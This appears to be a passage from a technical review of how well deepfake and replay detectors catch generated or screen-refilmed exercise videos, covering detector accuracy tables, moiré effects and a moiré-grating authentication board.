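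Football juggling is probably harder to generate than squats, because the ball must visibly touch the right part of the body. *PhyMotion*, which presents a method for making generated movement more realistic, still lists physically inconsistent contact with objects among its failures. Length is another obstacle, since the clips in the studies discussed here typically last 5 to 10 seconds, enough for a few squats. For a one-minute set, an attacker would need a generator that makes longer clips, or would have to join several, and the joins might show.

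### Detecting generated activity

*HumanForge* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing deepfake detectors on generated human actions. Its 18,849 generated clips come from 16 sets of generators and editing tools. They include talking faces and people dancing, handling objects and interacting with each other. The table shows the accuracy of three detectors. In the column for unseen generators, each detector was trained on clips from one source and tested on the other 15.

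| Detector | Familiar generators | Unseen generators | Familiar, heavy compression | Familiar, strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 99.8% | 62.8% | 75.6% | 89.8% |
| Effort | 99.7% | 60.7% | 75.8% | 88.1% |
| ResNet | 79.9% | 52.1% | 79.9% | 75.6% |

The two best detectors were almost perfect on familiar generators but not much better than guessing on unseen ones. The results on unseen generators are the more realistic guide for an exercise app, because its developers can't know which generator a user will choose. Video-language models without special training did no better, with average accuracies between 51.6% and 60.9%.

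Heavy compression and strong blur also made the two best detectors less accurate. Xu and colleagues conclude that these detectors depend on fine pixel patterns, which compression and blur remove. ResNet, a simpler image classifier, started out less accurate but lost little accuracy, presumably because it used coarser features. Xu and colleagues did not refilm any clips, but refilming a screen usually adds both blur and compression, so it would probably make the better detectors less accurate too.

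A detector that examines movement might work better on refilmed clips, because refilming preserves most of the original movement. *MotionPhys* (2026) tracks points through a video and looks for physically implausible motion. On one dataset, it correctly identified 72.8% of the generated videos and 84.2% of the real ones. Its overall accuracy was the highest of the methods compared, but the test included no results for refilmed clips.

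Other researchers have built collections for more specific tasks. *HumanSAM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sorts generated videos of people by whether the error is in the body's shape, appearance or motion. *ActivityForensics* (2026) presents what it calls the first large dataset for finding the part of a video in which someone has altered an activity. This could matter when a cheat films most of a set honestly and generates only the last few repetitions.

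### Deepfake detectors on refilmed faces

*Through the Lens* (Tariq, Heo and colleagues, 2025) measured how refilming affects deepfake detectors, using only videos of faces. The researchers played 401 real and 401 fake videos from five public collections on four monitors. They filmed the screens from 35 centimetres away with an iPhone 13 and a Samsung S22 Plus, with the room lights on and off. The 16 combinations of monitor, phone and lighting produced 12,832 ten-second videos, or 35.64 hours, but only 802 different clips.

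They then ran 15 existing detectors on the original and refilmed videos and compared the AUC. AUC is given here as a percentage, so random guessing gives 50. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Original | LG | BenQ | Lenovo | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCViT | 95.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| AltFreezing | 92.5 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 82.9 |
| LipForensics | 90.6 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 84.4 | 79.8 |
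| FTCN | 90.2 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 68.9 |
| MAT | 87.0 | 72.4 | 74.9 | 80.1 | 76.6 |
| Capsule | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 66.6 |

Refilming lowered AUC by an average of 10.7 percentage points and by at most 25.4. These units come from the detailed results, although the abstract gives the largest loss as a percentage and the conclusion describes it as a loss of accuracy. The detector with the largest loss was probably FTCN, for which it would be a relative loss of 28%. Room lighting made little difference.

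Tariq and colleagues also filmed 72 videos from an angle of 45 degrees or with a hand-held phone. In the hand-held videos, AltFreezing's score fell from a perfect 100 to 59.4, while MAT's rose from 71.9 to 82.9. With so few videos, these differences are weak evidence about the effect of the angle.

These results do not show how many refilmed fakes would pass as real. Tariq and colleagues refilmed both the real and the fake videos, and the AUC measures only how well a detector separates the two groups. A detector with a low AUC might classify every refilmed video as fake, which would stop the fakes, or every one as real, which would let them through. An operator would need the two error rates at a fixed threshold to tell these cases apart.

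### Moiré, blur and attempts to remove them

Deepfake detectors look for small flaws left by generation, such as unnatural texture or faint edges around a swapped face. Refilming can hide these flaws by blurring fine detail and adding moiré, a pattern that covers the picture. Tariq and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to moiré, but their experiments do not separate its effect from those of blur, colour changes and the second round of compression.

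A test that blurred the original videos without refilming them suggests that moiré may not be the main cause of the detectors' lower scores. Moderate blur reduced the score of one detector, Rossler C23, from 86.5 to 74.5, and stronger blur reduced it to 67.5. Refilming had reduced it to between 67.4 and 74.5, depending on the screen. Both levels of blur lowered the score of another detector, MAT, more than refilming from any of the four screens did. Blur could therefore account for the whole loss in these two detectors, although nobody measured how blurred the refilmed videos were.

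Tariq and colleagues used software to add moiré to a subset of the videos and ran three detectors on them, with mixed results. With one of the two methods, MAT fell from 76.8 to 55.4, which is the loss of 21.4 percentage points reported in the abstract. But the same method raised Rossler C23 from 78.1 to 83.1 and CADDM, another detector, from 73.0 to 86.8. Tariq and colleagues do not explain these improvements, and the mixed results don't support a general claim that artificial moiré reduces performance by 21.4 points.

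Removing moiré from refilmed videos before detection made detectors perform worse on average. Tariq and colleagues cleaned the refilmed videos with five versions of moiré-removal software and tested 11 detectors. The detectors' average AUC was 81.6 on the original videos, 73.0 after refilming and 66.9 after cleaning. The researchers suggest that the software removes some of the traces of generation along with the moiré.

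The abstract reports a loss of up to 17.2 points from cleaning. This is the average loss with the worst of the five versions, measured against the original videos, so half of it comes from the refilming. The cleaning itself lowered the average by 8.6 points with that version and by 1.5 with the best one. Almost all of the 1.5 comes from LipForensics, which lost 16 points, while six of the 11 detectors improved slightly. LipForensics analyses changes in the mouth over time, and software that cleans each frame separately may disturb them. In a much smaller test with software designed for video, LipForensics improved from 87.5 to 90.6.

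Training on refilmed videos worked better than cleaning them. On lightly compressed refilmed videos, further training raised MAT's accuracy from 66.1% to 91.8%. The test may have used the same monitors as the training, so the gain may be smaller on an unfamiliar screen. All four monitors were LCDs, and Tariq and colleagues recommend adding OLED screens.

### Combining a replay detector with a deepfake detector

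Refilming may hide the traces of generation, but it also adds traces of a display. A replay detector looks for these and doesn't need to know whether the clip shows a real event. The two kinds of detector could therefore cover for each other:

| Clip | Traces of a display | Traces of generation |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording, refilmed | Yes | No |
| Generated clip, refilmed | Yes | Weakened |
| Generated clip, inserted after the lens | No | Yes |
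| Real recording, inserted after the lens | No | No |

Apparently nobody has measured both on the same refilmed clips. Tariq and colleagues did not run a replay detector on their videos, although the collection would suit such a test for faces.

The benefit of combining a deepfake detector with a replay detector depends on whether they miss the same clips. A very good copy shows few traces of the screen but should preserve more of the flaws from generation, while a poor copy hides those flaws but looks more like a replay. This would favour the defender, unless some copies are blurred enough to defeat the deepfake detector but still good enough to pass the replay detector. Heavy compression could also weaken both kinds of trace.

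Even if their errors were independent, adding a deepfake detector could cost more than it gained. Suppose an app combined *MotionPhys* with the three-crop ensemble from the 2021 juggling study, and each kept its published error rates. (They come from very different footage, so this is only an illustration.)

| Check | Refilmed generated clips missed | Honest clips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Replay detector alone | 8.9% | 6.1% |
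| Both detectors | 2.4% | 20.9% |

Adding the deepfake detector would catch another 6.5 of every 100 attacks but more than triple the false alarms. For refilmed clips, improving the replay detector would probably be better than adding the deepfake detector. A deepfake detector is more useful against generated clips inserted after the lens, because there is no display for a replay detector to find.

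Deepfake detectors and replay detectors need different training. A deepfake detector for social media should accept a real news clip that someone has filmed from a television, so Tariq and colleagues label refilmed real videos as real. A detector trained this way learns to ignore signs that a video was filmed from a screen. In an exercise app, however, every refilmed performance is an attack, whether or not the original was real.

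### A grating in the scene

In *Moiré Video Authentication*, Qing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose using moiré to prove that a video is real. They place a small board in the scene, and a speaker could wear it as a badge. The board has two layers of fine parallel lines with slightly different spacing. Where the layers overlap, the camera records broad stripes called fringes. When the camera moves sideways, the rear layer appears to shift slightly behind the front one, so the fringes move.

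The prototype has a sheet of narrow lenses 0.508 millimetres apart in front of a printed pattern with lines 0.52 millimetres apart. The fringes are about 22 millimetres apart and move about 42 times as far as the layers appear to shift. With a 1-millimetre gap between the layers, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways at a distance of 2 metres makes the layers appear to shift by 0.05 millimetres and the fringes move by about 2.1 millimetres.

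The same camera movement also shifts the whole board in the picture. Let *g* be the gap between the layers, *p* the spacing of the rear lines, *D* the distance to the camera, *f* the camera's focal length and Δ*x* its sideways movement. The change in the position of the fringes within their cycle, Δ*φ*, and the shift of the board in the picture, Δ*u*, are approximately:

Δ*φ* = 2π*g*Δ*x* ÷ (*pD*)

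Δ*u* = *f*Δ*x* ÷ *D*

Both contain Δ*x* ÷ *D*, so combining them removes the unknown distance:

Δ*φ* = [2π*g* ÷ (*pf*)] × Δ*u*

The part in square brackets stays constant for a given board and camera. In a real video, the fringes and the board should therefore move in proportion, with a correlation close to 1. The checking software doesn't need the distance or the focal length, but it must correct for rotation, because turning the camera moves the board in the picture without moving the fringes. The prototype does this with four printed markers at the corners of the board.

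Qing and colleagues filmed 87 real videos of 12 people in 29 scenes, mostly indoors and at distances of 1 to 3 metres. They then tried to make fakes with the generators Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine and LTX-2. None could produce convincing fringes from a text description, so the researchers also gave each generator the first frame of a real video. They discarded more than 200 clips with obvious faults and kept the 92 that looked most real.

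The average correlation was 0.87 for real videos and 0.57 for generated ones, with an AUC of 0.845. The choice of fakes made the test harder than it would be in practice, and the researchers also corrected the tracking of the generated boards by hand. But the scores still don't separate real from generated videos well enough for a check that rejects users automatically. The most accurate threshold was 0.927, above the average for real videos. If both figures use the same score, which is unclear from the paper, many real videos would fail. The software also compares movements over 30 frames, which last half a second in the real videos and more than a second in the generated ones, so the two groups were not tested under the same conditions.

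An exercising body could make the check less reliable. When a simulated board with two sets of fringes rotated in several directions at once, the average correlations were only 0.67 and 0.57, about as low as for generated video. The software still classified the board as probably real when it combined the two. Qing and colleagues also say that severe motion blur, poor light and heavy compression need further work. The check cannot work if neither the board nor the camera moves.

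Qing and colleagues do not test or discuss replaying a real recording of the board on a screen and refilming it. Such a recording would already contain valid fringes. If the second camera stood still, it would record the fringes and the board moving together as they did in the original, so the correlation should stay high. The fringes are broad enough to survive on an ordinary display, even if the fine lines do not. A moving second camera might reveal the replay, because it would shift the board in the picture without changing the fringes, but someone cheating at an exercise app can avoid this by putting the phone on a stand.

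Qing and colleagues consider someone who copies the board from one video into another. They argue that this would fail because the copied fringes would not match the board's movement in the new video. Replaying the whole picture avoids that mismatch. The check also covers only the board, so it can't detect changes elsewhere in the picture. Qing and colleagues acknowledge that a face swap would pass.

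They suggest exposing face swaps in video calls by asking the participant to wave the board in front of his face. An exercise app could use a similar request as a challenge-response test. A generator that could respond in time would still have to draw the fringes correctly, so the board would make the response harder to fake.
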